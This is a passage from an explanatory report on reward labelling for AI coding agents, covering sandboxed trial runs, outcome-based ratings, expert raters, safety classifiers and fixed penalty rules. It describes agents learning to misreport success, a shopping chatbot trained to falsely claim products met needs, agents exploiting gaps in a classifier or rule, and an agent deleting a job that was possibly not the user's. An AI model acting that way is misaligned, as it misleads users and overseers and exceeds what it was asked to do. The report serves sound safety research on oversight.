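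Frequent test items may make raters more alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But raters could also learn to recognise the tests, and if every planted dangerous item is an obvious deletion command, they can pass without reading any scripts.

### Showing raters the consequences

If raters miss dangers because they can't work out what a command does, the company can run both commands on isolated copies of the project and show raters the results. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that does this for programs. Users saw two models' programs running and could interact with them and edit the code before voting. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which about 4,700 had at least two exchanges, a program that ran and a vote.

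Zhuo and colleagues argue that people often misjudge code they haven't run, and cite earlier research in support. Their own evidence on accuracy comes from AI judges, most of which agreed with people's votes much more reliably when they could see the results of running the code. They did not compare people's votes with and without running the code, so the benefit to human raters is plausible but unmeasured.

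The site showed neither result until both programs had finished, so that users wouldn't favour the faster model. This could also help with dangerous commands. If raters prefer a dangerous command because it looks quicker, hiding the difference in speed would lower *q*, and a *q* of 0.5 or below can't reverse the order even if nobody notices the danger. Users could also vote that both answers were bad, though the site's ranking treats this like a tie.

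A trial run helps only if its results show the danger. Two web pages can look identical while one sends private data to a stranger, so raters would need a list of files changed and data sent. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs and still accepted many wrong ones. The trial also has to run on a copy that matches the real machine, or the build folder that contains `/home` will look safe to delete.

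Some consequences take longer to appear. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when labels come after the outcome is known. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater learned something about how the purchase turned out. A language model played the shopper, the rater and the simulated world during training. Afterwards, 200 people used the chatbots:

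| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were almost equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which chatbot was better. The first chatbot had learned to say that products met the customer's needs when they did not. An agent that leaves a folder out of a backup but reports success would get good immediate ratings for the same reason.

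Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can help even when it is inaccurate, as long as the agent's own claims don't influence the simulation. For commands, the company could restore the backup and check what is missing before asking for a label. This would be harder for a leaked password, which may cause no visible harm until someone uses it months later. Rating shopping advice is also very different from rating commands, and no published study appears to have tested delayed labels on dangerous commands.

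### Expert raters and AI help

Better raters would help even if they supplied only some of the labels. If most raters catch 13.6% of dangers and the rest catch 66.3%, the better group needs to label about 28% of the pairs for most labels to favour the safe command when *q* is 0.7. Such raters are hard to find. Seniority helped little in the code-review experiments, and in the 2026 experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues with a compromised agent, technical experts were often deceived more easily than others. A company would do better to choose raters by their results on test pairs for each kind of danger than by years of experience.

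AI help looks more promising for dangers that a model can already detect. OpenAI's critic found more planted bugs than paid raters did but also raised more false alarms, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the commands in its experiment. The safety company Apollo Research later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the changes it made after seeing some of these attacks cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%, and that the classifier also did better on unseen attacks.

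The benefit could be much smaller on unclear cases. In the test by Ji and colleagues, where requests were vague about an action's target or scale, an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 29.7% of the dangerous actions it checked, and it blocked harmless ones about as often. If a rater with a catch rate of 13.6% worked with that classifier and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 39% of the dangerous actions it checks, compared with a threshold of about 29% at a *q* of 0.7. Independence is a generous assumption, because Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed.

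If the same classifier also helped to label the training data, the agent would earn high rewards for dangerous actions that the classifier doesn't recognise, and so learn to take them. The classifier would then fail to stop those actions in use. Using different models for labelling and blocking would reduce this risk, though both might still miss some of the same actions.

### Fixed rules for clear cases

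Some dangers are clear enough that a company doesn't need to ask raters about them. A rule can label any command that deletes a user's whole home folder as worse than a safe alternative, whatever the rater chose. Anthropic already does something similar when its agents are in use. Its auto mode classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

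Developers can also change the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. In the earlier example, that penalty is 0.43. It would keep the dangerous command at its original 1% instead of letting it rise to 42%, and a larger penalty would push it below 1%. They did not test this correction, but they cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced flattery.

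Such a penalty requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour, and training can teach an agent to exploit the detector's mistakes. A rule against `rm -rf /` is easy to write, but a program can get around it by deleting the same files without that command. A rule based on which files disappear in a trial run would be harder to evade.

Rules also can't determine what a user meant. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job is harmless if it belongs to the user, but this one might have been someone else's. A rater couldn't have told whose job it was from the command either. The agent should have asked which job to cancel.
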